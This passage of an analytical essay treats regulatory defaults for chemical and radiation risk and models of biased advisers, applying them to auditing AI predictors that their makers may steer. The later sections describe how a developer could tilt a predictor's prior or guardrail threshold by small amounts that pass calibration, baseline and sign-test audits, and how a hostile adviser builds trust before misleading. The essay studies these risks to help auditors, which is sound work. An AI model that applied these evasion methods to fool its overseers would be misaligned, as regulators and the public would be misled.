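| Curve | Risk at 25 mg | At 50 mg | At 100 mg | At 1 mg | At 0.1 mg |
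|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 16% | 30% | 50% | No data | No data |
| One-hit | 15.9% | 29.3% | 50% | 1 in 145 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Weibull | 12.3% | 26.0% | 50% | 1 in 360 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Probit | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Threshold | 13.6% | 28.0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The best and worst of the four curves differ by only 0.7 bits in their fit to the tumour data, but at 0.1 milligrams the one-hit estimate is about 2,200 times the probit estimate. As with the two hypotheses about the bacterium, the data barely change the odds the analyst assigned to the curves.

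If 10% of untreated rats developed tumours, researchers testing a dose of 0.1 milligrams would need more than 3 million rats in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the risk predicted by the one-hit model.

Two curves of the same type can differ greatly in how cautious they are. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan proposed calculating a "virtually safe dose", at which the estimated risk would be very low, such as 1 in 100 million. They used a probit curve as a conservative choice, although the probit curve in the table gives the lowest estimate apart from the threshold's. Their curve differs because they fixed its slope at one standard deviation for each tenfold change in dose instead of fitting it to the data. A probit curve with that slope, drawn through the 25-milligram result, gives a risk of 1 in 2,900 at 0.1 milligrams, about 1,100 times the fitted curve's estimate.

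### From the point of departure to a low dose

Regulators traditionally handled low doses in two ways, according to the National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation*. For many chemicals, they took a dose that had no observed effect in animals and divided it by a safety factor. For radiation, they extended a curve from high doses down to low ones.

The US National Research Council examined such choices in its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Its committee found that science often leaves several defensible options at the same step. It recommended that agencies write general guidelines for choosing among them, and that they distinguish the estimate of a risk from the decision about what to do. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on this advice in its 1986 *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment*, which it replaced in 2005 with new guidelines of the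 same title.

The 2005 guidelines divide the calculation into two steps. In the first, according to EPA, assessors fit the same kind of curve to the observed data regardless of how the chemical causes cancer. From this curve they take a point of departure, usually a cautious (lower-confidence-limit) estimate of the dose that causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals. The four curves in the table reach 10% at doses between 15 and 21 milligrams, so the choice of curve matters little in this step.

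The second step depends on the mode of action, the sequence of events by which the chemical causes cancer. Assessors draw a straight line from the point of departure down to zero if the chemical damages DNA directly, or if nobody knows how it acts. They may use a threshold approach instead if they have enough evidence to establish the mode of action and show that risk is not proportional to dose at low doses.

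Suppose the point of departure for the rats is 10 milligrams, and ignore the conversion from rats to people. The straight line gives

risk = 0.1 × dose / 10,

so a daily dose of 0.1 milligrams carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the regulator tolerates a risk of one in a million, the limit is 0.0001 milligrams.

Under the threshold approach, assessors divide the point of departure by uncertainty factors. A factor of 10 for differences between rats and people, and another 10 for differences among people, give

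10 / (10 × 10) = 0.1 milligrams.

The dose limit under the threshold approach carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer if the straight-line assumption is correct. The limit under the straight-line assumption is 1,000 times lower.

Most of this gap comes from how much caution the regulator adds. With a total uncertainty factor of 10,000, the threshold approach would give a limit of 0.001 milligrams, which is the same limit the straight-line approach gives if the regulator tolerates a risk of 1 in 100,000. Anyone comparing two assessments needs to know the uncertainty factor or tolerated risk each one used, as well as the method.

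### How much evidence a departure needs

In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a National Research Council committee advised EPA to list its defaults, explain the basis for each, and state what would justify departing from it. The members disagreed about how high to set the standard for departure. Adam Finkel defended defaults that were cautious but plausible, while Roger McClellan and Warner North wanted EPA to make fuller use of current science, including evidence of lower risks.

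EPA moved towards the second view in its 2005 guidelines. Assessors were to analyse all the available evidence first and use a default only where gaps remained. Previously, they had started with the default and asked whether the evidence justified leaving it. *Science and Decisions*, the National Research Council's 2009 report, recommended a stricter test: EPA should keep a default unless the alternative was clearly superior.

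Critics usually complain that defaults are themselves biased towards caution. If the probit curve were correct in the rat example, the straight line would overstate the risk at 0.1 milligrams about 3,000-fold. An unnecessary limit costs money and may push manufacturers towards a worse substitute. Defenders reply that wasting resources on an overcautious limit is a different kind of error from setting a lax one that can kill people who never agreed to the risk. More tumour data would not resolve this argument, because it is about values.

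Defaults do not all err in the same direction. The 2009 committee pointed out that agencies also rely on unwritten defaults. In particular, they often treat an unstudied chemical as if it posed no risk. A manufacturer could exploit this by not testing its product, much as an owner of unfavourable data could by withholding it.

### Formaldehyde

Formaldehyde, a gas used to make wood glues and many other products, has become the main American test of when an agency may drop the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, even at low doses. EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which supplies toxicity values to other offices, released its first draft assessment of formaldehyde in 2010. The American Council on Science and Health's *Formaldehyde Breaks Free from the Shackles of IRIS* recounts that, after a suspension and several revisions, IRIS scientists concluded that inhaled formaldehyde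 causes two cancers of the nose and throat and one form of leukaemia. They calculated the risk without a threshold, which means they assumed that any dose carries some risk. EPA relied on the IRIS values in the evaluation it completed in December 2024 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals.

A year later, under a new administration, the agency proposed to drop those values. EPA (2025) argued in a December notice that preventing irritation of the eyes, nose and throat would also protect people against cancer, and that a threshold approach made a separate numerical estimate of cancer risk unnecessary. PolicyRisk's *Toxic Update Alert* gives the proposed point of departure as 0.3 parts per million over 15 minutes, with an uncertainty factor of 1 for differences among people. A factor of 10 would lower the level to 0.03 parts per million. The draft therefore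 changed the effect that EPA measured, the allowance for sensitive people and the shape of the dose-response curve.

EPA's *Revised Draft Unreasonable Risk Determination for Formaldehyde* (2025) still finds an unreasonable risk from short-term inhalation and skin contact. But the proposal would raise the exposure EPA allows workers and remove some uses from the list of those with unreasonable long-term risks, according to Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation Of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift In Regulatory Priorities*.

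Supporters argue that the evidence meets the conditions for a threshold. An industry panel quoted in Woodworking Network's *EPA releases updated draft risk calculation for Formaldehyde* favours a "portal-of-entry" account, in which formaldehyde acts on the tissue it first touches and has a threshold there. EPA also cites its advisory committees, and AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health scientists, confirms that EPA's chemicals committee, its Human Studies Review Board and the National Academies had all criticised the IRIS values.

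California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA, 2026) told EPA that ignoring the cancer calculation was inconsistent with EPA's own guidelines, and objected to removing the factor for differences among people. The UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment wrote that EPA had not previously assumed zero cancer risk below some level in its work under the amended law.

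The portal-of-entry account is more persuasive for nasal cancers than for leukaemia, which begins in the bone marrow. A threshold for irritation protects against every cancer in the IRIS assessment only if the leukaemia finding is wrong or leukaemia has a similar threshold. Advisers can criticise the IRIS values without showing that either is true, or that the irritation threshold meets the standard for departing from the default.

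Each side accuses the other of imposing the answer from above. The environmental group NRDC notes in *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026) that former chemical-industry lobbyists and lawyers now oversee EPA's policy on toxic substances. In its announcement, EPA complained that the previous administration had directed EPA offices to use the IRIS values. Neither charge shows whether a threshold exists, but both are reasons to ask for evidence that people outside the agency can check.

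Public comments closed on 2 February 2026. In early September, EPA's page *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* still listed the December 2025 draft as the latest step, and in October NRDC described the change as an effort that had not yet succeeded.

### The linear no-threshold model for radiation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces the same choice about radiation. It uses the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which treats the added risk of cancer as proportional to dose down to zero. When the NRC adopted the model in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It chose the model as a matter of policy, in the absence of convincing evidence for a threshold.

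Low doses are hard to study because cancer is so common. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that the NRC calculates an extra 100 millirem a year, the current limit for the public, would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would have to follow two groups of about 200,000 people until they died. Even then, a small difference in smoking between the groups could hide or mimic the effect.

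In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model. The petitioners claimed that low doses of radiation were beneficial, and wanted to raise the annual limit for workers from 5 rem to 10 rem and apply the same limit to the public. The commission denied the petitions in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021). In voting, one commissioner opposed any weakening of the rules without convincing evidence that low doses are harmless.

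In a May 2025 executive order, the president called the linear model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider it, as part of a plan to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a revision of its radiation standards that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called potentially the most significant since 1991, but it kept the linear model. It found no "regulation-ready" alternative and no scientific consensus on a threshold, and cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

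The proposal instead removes the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). According to Pappas, operators would not have to reduce a public dose already below 25 millirem a year, and could weigh costs against benefits for doses between 25 and 100. The current objective for radioactive wastewater is 3 millirem a year. The NRC's linear figures put the lifetime risk at about 1 in 9,500 for 3 millirem a year and about 1 in 1,100 for 25. The risk an operator could leave unreduced would rise eightfold, although the commission's estimate of the risk per millirem would stay the same.

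The NRC argues that ALARA had lost its focus on what was reasonable, and that companies were spending heavily to remove very small risks. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist interviewed by Pappas, agrees that operators just drove doses as low as possible. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the commission confirmed the science behind the model while giving in to political pressure to weaken protection. The two positions are partly compatible, because a regulator can consistently believe that a small dose carries a small risk and that removing that risk costs too much. But it then has to defend the trade-off openly as a judgement about costs.

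The commission took comments until 31 August 2026. In November it published a final rule on licensing hearings under the same executive order, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, but it had apparently not yet finished the radiation rule. The Energy Department, which sets its own rules, has already stopped using ALARA, according to Fortune (2026).

### What a public default leaves open

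A default protects against steering mainly because officials choose it for a whole class of cases before they see the results of any one. Without a default, an analyst who wanted to approve the chemical in the rat example could look at the tumours, choose the probit curve and truthfully say that it fitted. The default means the analyst has to ask for an exception, and opponents can calculate the answer with and without it. OEHHA could object to the formaldehyde draft in specific terms because EPA had published the conditions for a threshold twenty years earlier. The NRC's case suggests that a default can also withstand some pressure, since a direct presidential order did not produce evidence for a threshold.

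A default constrains only the choices it covers. EPA's guidelines would not prevent an assessor from favouring one study over another, and the linear model did not determine what an operator must do about 25 millirem. The developer of an AI predictor could adopt a respected public prior unchanged and still steer the predictions by selecting the data or setting the guardrail's threshold. A default also does not bind the people who have the authority to replace it. It makes steering harder to hide, but that helps little if those people are willing to steer openly.

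A predictor that copied the regulatory default and gave the straight line all the weight would also treat caution as a fact about the chemical. EPA uses the line as a deliberately cautious estimate for setting limits and does not claim that it is certainly true. The regulator's choice reflects a view about which mistakes are worse, so it does not show how much weight the line deserves against a threshold.

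A developer could follow the 1983 committee's advice by keeping that view out of the prior and putting it in the guardrail, where a lower threshold for blocking an action would give similar protection. The published default would still be a useful reference point. If developers committed to it in advance, they could report its answer beside their own, with the evidence for any difference.

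## How far to trust a predictor whose maker may be biased

Most questions put to a predictor have no published default to compare the answer with. A regulator must then decide how much weight to give the answer when the predictor's maker may want a particular result. Economists have studied this decision for human advisers since the early 1980s. In their models, an adviser with its own interests sends a message, and a listener who knows or suspects those interests decides what to do.

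### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much information such messages can carry when the adviser and the listener want different things.

Suppose a company knows the highest safe dose of its pesticide. The regulator wants to set the legal limit at that dose, but knows only that the dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 15 milligrams. The company wants a limit 0.75 milligrams higher than the safe dose. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual limit and the one it wants.

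The company cannot credibly report the exact dose. If the regulator believed exact reports, the company would add 0.75 to each one. If the regulator then subtracted 0.75, the company would add 1.5 instead, and each further correction would prompt a larger exaggeration. But the company can credibly report which range the dose falls in, as long as the ranges are wide enough to make exaggeration unattractive.

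Take a dose t on the boundary between two ranges, the lower of length ℓ and the upper of length ℓ′. The regulator sets the limit at the midpoint of whichever range the company reports, so the two possible limits are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. The company wants t + b, where b is its bias. If t + b were closer to one of the limits, a company with a dose near the boundary would sometimes report the wrong range. It must therefore lie halfway between them, which gives

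ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If there are N ranges and the whole scale has length 1, the lowest range has length

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

A bias of 0.75 milligrams on a scale of 15 makes b equal to 1/20. With three ranges, the lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 of the scale, so the cut-points are at 2 and 7 milligrams. Four ranges are impossible because the lowest would have a negative length. The company can therefore send at most three distinct messages, and the regulator sets a limit of 1, 4.5 or 11 milligrams in response. A company whose true dose is 2 milligrams wants a limit of 2.75, halfway between 1 and 4.5.

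The regulator's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1.9 milligrams with these messages and 4.3 without them. The messages are most precise at the low end, where the company is admitting something against its interest.

| Bias as a share of the scale | Most messages possible |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

With a bias of 1/4, dividing the scale into even two ranges would leave the lower one with a length of zero. The company's report then conveys nothing, and the regulator does best to set the limit at 7.5 milligrams whatever the report is. This can also happen when the bias is small. If the regulator ignores every message, the company has no reason to make its messages informative, and the regulator is right to ignore uninformative messages. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected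 errors in the original proof that equilibria with ranges exist, but confirmed the theorem.

The regulator in this example knows the size and direction of the bias. Disclosure rules are meant to provide that knowledge, but Chung and Harbaugh found that making an expert's incentives transparent can improve communication without ensuring unbiased advice.

### Language models in the adviser's role

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used this theory to test eight language models. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, a bias, and a rule that rewarded it for getting the listener to choose the true number plus the bias. It then sent one short message.

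The models revealed far more than the theory predicts for an adviser pursuing its own payoff. They mostly reported the true number plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Those averages exclude one model that often failed to follow the required format. Telling the models to maximise the payoff had almost the same effect as telling them to be honest.

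The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the listener was a statistical program that had learned how much to subtract by training on other messages and their true numbers. On a data-silent query, nobody has the true answers needed to learn that correction, so a constant exaggeration could go uncorrected.

When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models reported a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models hardly ever did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can communicate strategically but do not unless asked. This is limited reassurance about a biased developer, who can prompt a model to communicate strategically.

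People also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, according to the experiments reviewed in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Listeners sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes discount them too heavily.

### A good record and rising stakes

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives and can judge them only by what the adviser does. Consistently accurate advice builds trust, so even a hostile adviser tells the truth while little is at stake. It misleads the listener once a question is important enough to be worth losing its reputation over.

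Suppose a hostile adviser expects ten questions with a stake of 1 each, followed by one with a stake of 100. If it misleads the listener, it gains the stake, but the listener finds out and never trusts it again. Misleading on the first question would gain 1 and lose the chance to gain 100. The adviser therefore answers the first ten questions truthfully and misleads on the eleventh, when ten correct answers have given the listener reason to trust it. If more valuable questions always lay ahead, the adviser might stay truthful for much longer. For this reason, Sobel also sees reputation as a reason for long relationships that no contract enforces.

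A predictor's correct answers may be weak evidence that its maker is honest. Suppose a regulator starts with a 90% probability that the maker is honest, or odds of 9 to 1. The predictor then answers 1,000 testable questions correctly. If a biased maker's predictor would have done the same, the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule the odds remain 9 to 1.

The record would be evidence about the maker's honesty if a biased maker's predictor were more likely to make mistakes on the testable questions. If bias added a 0.1% chance of error on each question, a perfect run of 1,000 would raise the probability that the maker is honest from 90% to 96%. If it added 1%, the probability would rise above 99.999%. But a maker who wants to steer only data-silent queries has no reason to let the predictor make mistakes on the others. So although the good record is strong evidence that the predictor is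 competent, it is almost no evidence of what the maker wants.

Now suppose the regulator asks whether a new product is harmful, and initially thinks harm is as likely as not. For simplicity, the predictor can answer only "harmful" or "harmless". The data do not settle the question. An honest maker's predictor would be right 90% of the time because its prior draws on experience with similar products. A biased maker's predictor would always answer "harmless".

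| Probability that the maker is honest | Probability of harm after "harmless" | Probability of harm after "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 17% | 90% |
| 50% | 37% | 90% |
| 0% | 50% | Answer never occurs |

A regulator should give full weight to an answer that goes against the maker's interest, even if it hardly trusts the maker, because only an honest maker's predictor would give that answer. This works only if the regulator knows which answer the maker wants. A company that secretly wanted to block a competitor's product could exploit this rule by making its predictor answer that the product is harmful.

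Concern for reputation can also distort an honest maker's predictions. When the predictor answers "harmless", the regulator's confidence that the maker is honest falls from 90% to 82%, because a biased maker's predictor is more likely to give that answer. An honest maker that wants the regulator to believe its later predictions may therefore be tempted to choose a prior that overstates harm.

Reputation is also less useful with a steered predictor than with the adviser in Sobel's model. The hostile adviser can exploit its reputation only once, because the listener then discovers the deception. But if no observation ever settles a data-silent query, the maker can steer the answer, keep its reputation and do it again. It can do this from the day the predictor goes into use, without waiting for the stakes to rise.

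### Persuading people with an interpretation

An adviser can also influence people who already have all the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, studied a persuader who offers an interpretation of known data, meaning an account of how probable the data would be in each possible state of the world. The audience keeps its own prior over those states and adopts the persuader's interpretation if it makes the data at least as probable as the audience's own interpretation does.

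In their main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor begins with a uniform prior over the entrepreneur's chance of success and assumes this chance never changes. The five results then imply a 57% chance that the next company will succeed. A persuader who wants the investment suggests that the entrepreneur's ability changed after the second failure, so that only the three successes matter. This raises the predicted chance to 80%.

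The suggestion is false in the example, but it fits the five results better, giving them a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the true assumption of a constant chance. An investor who chooses between the two by fit will choose the false one.

The fit condition does limit the persuader. Let F be the probability that the audience's own interpretation gives to the data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability of the data. The likelihood cannot exceed 1, and the persuader's interpretation must give the data a probability of at least F. Therefore

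posterior probability of a state ≤ prior probability / F.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate the limit with a broker who wants a client to invest in a fund. The client believes that 20% of such funds are good, and that a good fund has high returns in 75% of years and a bad one in 25%. The client therefore gives high returns a probability of 35%. After a year of high returns, the client gives the fund a 43% chance of being good, but would invest only at 50% or more.

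If the broker claimed that only good funds have high returns, last year's result would have had just a 20% probability, so the client would reject the claim as a worse fit. The broker can raise the client's belief that the fund is good to at most 20%/35%, or 57%, which is enough for the client to invest. If the client had believed that only 10% of funds were good, the limit would have been 33%, and no interpretation could have persuaded them to invest.

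The limit weakens as the data become less probable under the audience's own interpretation. The entrepreneur's five results had a probability of one in 60, so the persuader could raise the predicted chance of success to 99% if the investor would consider any interpretation. A long and varied record can therefore help a persuader, because any particular long record is improbable and leaves room for many interpretations. More data limit the persuader only if the audience accepts a single interpretation of them.

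For a predictor, the most important condition is that the persuader cannot change the audience's prior. In the bacterium example, T1 (the release is harmless) had a baseline prior of 2⁻²¹. Suppose T1 and T2 (the release does harm) both made the trial results certain, so that the results had an overall probability of 2⁻²⁰. T1's probability is then already at its limit of 2⁻²¹/2⁻²⁰, or 0.5, so no reinterpretation that fits the trials as well could make the release look safer. But a designer who controls the prior can raise T1's probability to 0.99 without affecting the fit, as the 99-to-1 split did. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a persuader who could propose any prior as well as any likelihood could produce any belief in an audience willing to consider the proposal.

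New data can expose an interpretation that somebody fitted to old data. Jim Collins's business book *Good to Great* (2001) studied 11 companies chosen because they had beaten the stock market for 15 years, and credited their success to factors such as humble management. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the returns Collins had were eight times as probable assuming the companies' average performance changed at the start of those 15 years as they were assuming it stayed constant. For nearly 20 years afterwards, the companies did slightly worse than average. With those years included, the returns were 25% less probable assuming the change than assuming constant performance.

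An audience can be misled even when the true interpretation is available, because a persuader can tailor a false one to data that have already arrived, and the truth often fits those data less well. Competition between persuaders may not help. Persuaders who compete on fit are pushed towards interpretations that make the data look inevitable, and data that seem inevitable give the audience no reason to change its mind. In one example, a trial where all the evidence is open to interpretation, a juror who hears both the defence and the prosecution ends up with the verdict the juror's prior already favoured.

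These results assume a somewhat naive audience, one that chooses a single interpretation, has no prior over interpretations and ignores that the persuader saw the data first. A regulator could penalise interpretations that seem tailored to the results. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main conclusions still hold when the audience averages interpretations or demands a better fit from persuaders with known interests. However, demanding a better fit tends to make the audience respond less to all data, including data that should change its mind.

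### Bayesian persuasion

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed a persuader who chooses what evidence to collect but cannot change how the audience interprets it. The persuader commits to a method of investigation before knowing the result, and the audience sees both.

Their example is a prosecutor who brings defendants before a judge. Thirty per cent of the defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% probable. Without evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. It therefore incriminates 60% of defendants, and half of those incriminated are guilty. The judge convicts all of them, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and has made no mistake.

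The judge's beliefs remain correct on average. The judge assigns a 50% probability of guilt to 60% of defendants and zero to the rest, so the average is still 30%. By contrast, persuasion by interpretation can make an audience too optimistic on average, because it can give them the wrong likelihoods. Competition between lawyers who choose what evidence to collect can bring out all of it, whereas competing interpretations of the same evidence can cancel out its effect.

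A developer can use both methods. If it designs a trial programme in advance and publishes every result, its position resembles the prosecutor's. It might avoid testing the densities that would distinguish T1 from T2, but a regulator who knew the programme could at least allow for the gap. If it instead chooses the prior after seeing the results and does not disclose this, the regulator has no comparable protection.

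### Consulting several advisers

Consulting a second adviser can help a lot if the two have opposing interests. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the cheap-talk model to two fully informed advisers who speak in turn. If one wants a higher limit than the listener and the other wants a lower one, consulting both is always better than consulting either alone. Allowing a rebuttal can sometimes lead to full disclosure. But if both want a higher limit, the listener does no better with both than with the less biased one alone.

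Marco Battaglini showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) that two advisers can reveal even more when a decision has several parts. Suppose a regulator must set the permitted dose of a pesticide and the width of the unsprayed strip beside rivers. The manufacturer wants too high a dose but agrees with the regulator about the strip. A fishing association wants too wide a strip but agrees about the dose. The regulator can ask the manufacturer about the strip and the association about the dose, and both have reason to answer truthfully. This works however large the biases are, provided they concern different parts of the decision. If both advisers wanted a higher dose, the regulator would have no unbiased adviser to ask about the dose.

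The earlier calculation of trust shows that agreement among predictors is weaker evidence when their makers share an interest. Suppose several predictors all answer "harmless", and each maker has a 90% chance of being honest. Honest makers' predictors are right 90% of the time and err independently. The table compares makers whose honesty is independent with makers who share one interest and so are either all honest or all biased.

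| Predictors answering "harmless" | Harm if honesty is independent | Harm if all makers share one interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 12% |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 19% |

If the predictors' makers share interests, no number of agreeing predictors lowers the probability of harm below about 12%. Ten unanimous answers are less reassuring than two because ten honest predictors would all answer "harmless" only 35% of the time, even if the product were harmless. A hundred identical web pages suggested coordination for the same reason.

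Competing developers may still share interests. They may sell to the same industry or depend on the same investors, and all of them may benefit from a low estimate of the risks of AI. Even honest developers may use the same data and similar priors, and they will then tend to make the same mistakes on queries that the data do not settle. A regulator comparing their predictors would need to check for both problems.

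### Where the comparison with advisers fails

A human adviser decides what to report after learning the facts and considering how the listener will respond. A Bayesian predictor makes no such decision, so its maker has to build any strategy into the design before the question arrives. The ranges in the cheap-talk model are therefore a poor guide to the form of a predictor's answers. A steered predictor can return a probability to four decimal places, so the regulator cannot take that precision as a sign of honesty.

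The developer may also know less than the adviser in these models of advice. Crawford and Sobel's adviser knows the truth and decides how much of it to reveal. When the data do not settle a query, the developer may know no more about the harm than the regulator. Consulting an opponent then cannot uncover a fact the developer is hiding, but it may reveal another prior that fits the data equally well. The models apply more directly if the developer has private knowledge, such as an unpublished trial.

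A regulator may be able to inspect a predictor's design, which it can't do with a human adviser's motives. If the developer provides the prior, data and code, the regulator can rerun the predictor with a baseline prior and rely much less on the developer's reputation when judging the answer. If the developer provides only the answers, the regulator has to trust the developer in the same way it would trust a human adviser.

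Using one design for every query also limits how freely the maker can tailor its answers. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that a persuader does better by sending different private messages to people with different beliefs than by sending everyone the same message. If the same biological mechanism determines the damage threshold of a competitor's bacterium, a prior that favours T1 will help clear the competitor's product too. The regulator could ask about both products and would see an inconsistency if only one benefited.

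The restriction is weaker when a hypothesis affects only one product, because a designer can then change its weight without changing the answers about other products. It fails if customers receive different versions of the predictor, or if the maker changes the deployment instructions between queries, as happened with Grok. Even if a single design answers every query, one steered prior can influence every regulator and company that relies on it.

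## Testing a predictor's answers for signs of steering

An auditor who sees only a predictor's answers can still expose careless steering by choosing questions well. Such questions can also sometimes let a regulator work around steering that nobody can prove. They work only if the auditor and ordinary customers are using the same predictor, which the auditor cannot confirm from the answers alone.

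### Accuracy and calibration

The usual checks are accuracy on held-out data and calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Both checks compare answers with known outcomes, which data-silent queries lack. A steered predictor and an honest one that agree on every question with a known outcome will get the same score on any such check.

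Overall scores can hide steering even after the outcomes are known. Suppose a maker gets its predictor to give 1% instead of 50% to 40 statements predicting harm from the maker's products, and 20 of them come true. If the predictor also gave 1% to 4,000 other statements, and 40 of those came true, the combined rate is 60 in 4,040, or about 1.5%, which looks close to 1% on a calibration chart. An auditor who separately scored the 40 statements about the maker's products would find that half came true.

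### Comparing answers with a baseline

An auditor can put the same questions to the maker's predictor and to a second predictor that uses a baseline prior. With only the answers of the maker's predictor to work from, the auditor cannot change its prior alone, so the two may also disagree because of differences in training data, network design and random seeds. The prior hardly affects answers to questions that the data settle, so disagreement on those questions gives a rough measure of the other differences. If the two predictors typically differ by half a bit of log-odds on settled questions and by six bits on questions the data leave open, different priors are a likely cause, though one predictor may also have seen data on those topics that the other had not.

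A maker can pass this test by keeping its changes small. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 1%, and the baseline estimate is 1.5%. Lowering the estimate to 0.9% lets the action through but changes the log-odds by only 0.75 bits, which could look like ordinary variation. The comparison also misses any bias that the two predictors share, such as a hypothesis missing from both or an invented trial in public data.

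### A sign test for interested deviation

A single difference from the baseline is weak evidence about the maker's motives, but a tendency to favour the maker across many questions is stronger evidence. Suppose the auditor lists 40 questions that the data don't settle and on which the maker would clearly gain from a higher or a lower answer. The predictor's answer differs from the baseline in the maker's favour on 31 of them and in the opposite direction on the other nine.

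If each difference were independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 31 favourable ones would be

(C(40, 31) + C(40, 32) + … + C(40, 40)) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00034,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 40. Statisticians call this a one-sided sign test.

The 0.034% is the chance that a predictor with no lean would give a result this extreme, not the chance that the maker is honest. A regulator who tested 100 such predictors would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one result this extreme. The count fits best if each answer had a 77.5% chance of favouring the maker, which would make the result about 600 times as probable as even chances would. A regulator who started with a 1% probability of such a lean should therefore raise it to 86% at most, and the lean could still have an innocent cause.

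The test has little power against a maker that steers only a few answers. At the usual 5% significance level, the predictor fails only if at least 26 of the 40 answers favour the maker. If the maker steers five answers and the other 35 are equally likely to fall on either side, the predictor passes 84% of the time. A single steered answer leaves no pattern to detect. The test also doesn't measure the size of each difference, so a maker could balance the count by shifting unimportant answers slightly against its own interest. Weighting the questions by what is at stake would make this harder, provided the auditor sets the weights before seeing the answers.

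Answers are also rarely independent. Suppose the 40 questions form eight groups of five, and one assumption determines the direction of all the answers in a group. If six groups favour the maker, so do 30 answers. Treating the answers as independent gives a probability of 0.001 that 30 or more would favour the maker by chance, but the correct figure, for six or more groups out of eight, is 0.14.

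The way an auditor asks questions can also make the predictor's errors depend on each other. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable shared pattern in one model's errors when it answered each question independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Auditors can avoid this by varying both across questions, but new seeds won't remove the dependence if the predictor's prior applies one assumption to many products.

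The bias may be in the baseline rather than the predictor. Regulators deliberately make their low-dose defaults cautious, so an honest predictor could easily give lower risk estimates for most chemicals. The sign test would give a p-value of 0.00034 in either case. Asking matching questions about competitors' products can help distinguish the two. If the predictor also gives lower estimates than the baseline for 30 of 40 competing products, general optimism explains the pattern better than self-interest.

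### Predictors from opposed parties

If nobody has published a baseline that both sides accept, an auditor can compare predictors from parties that want different answers, such as a manufacturer and an environmental group. Economic models of advice suggest that agreement between opponents is more reassuring than agreement between allies. A steered predictor could pass this test only if its answers stayed close to those of the opponent's predictor, which would leave little room for steering, or if both predictors had the same bias.

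Shared bias is a realistic concern because separately trained models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Unrelated models would also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether models shared a developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

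A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An auditor could run the same comparison on questions with known answers before treating two predictors as independent on questions whose answers are unknown.

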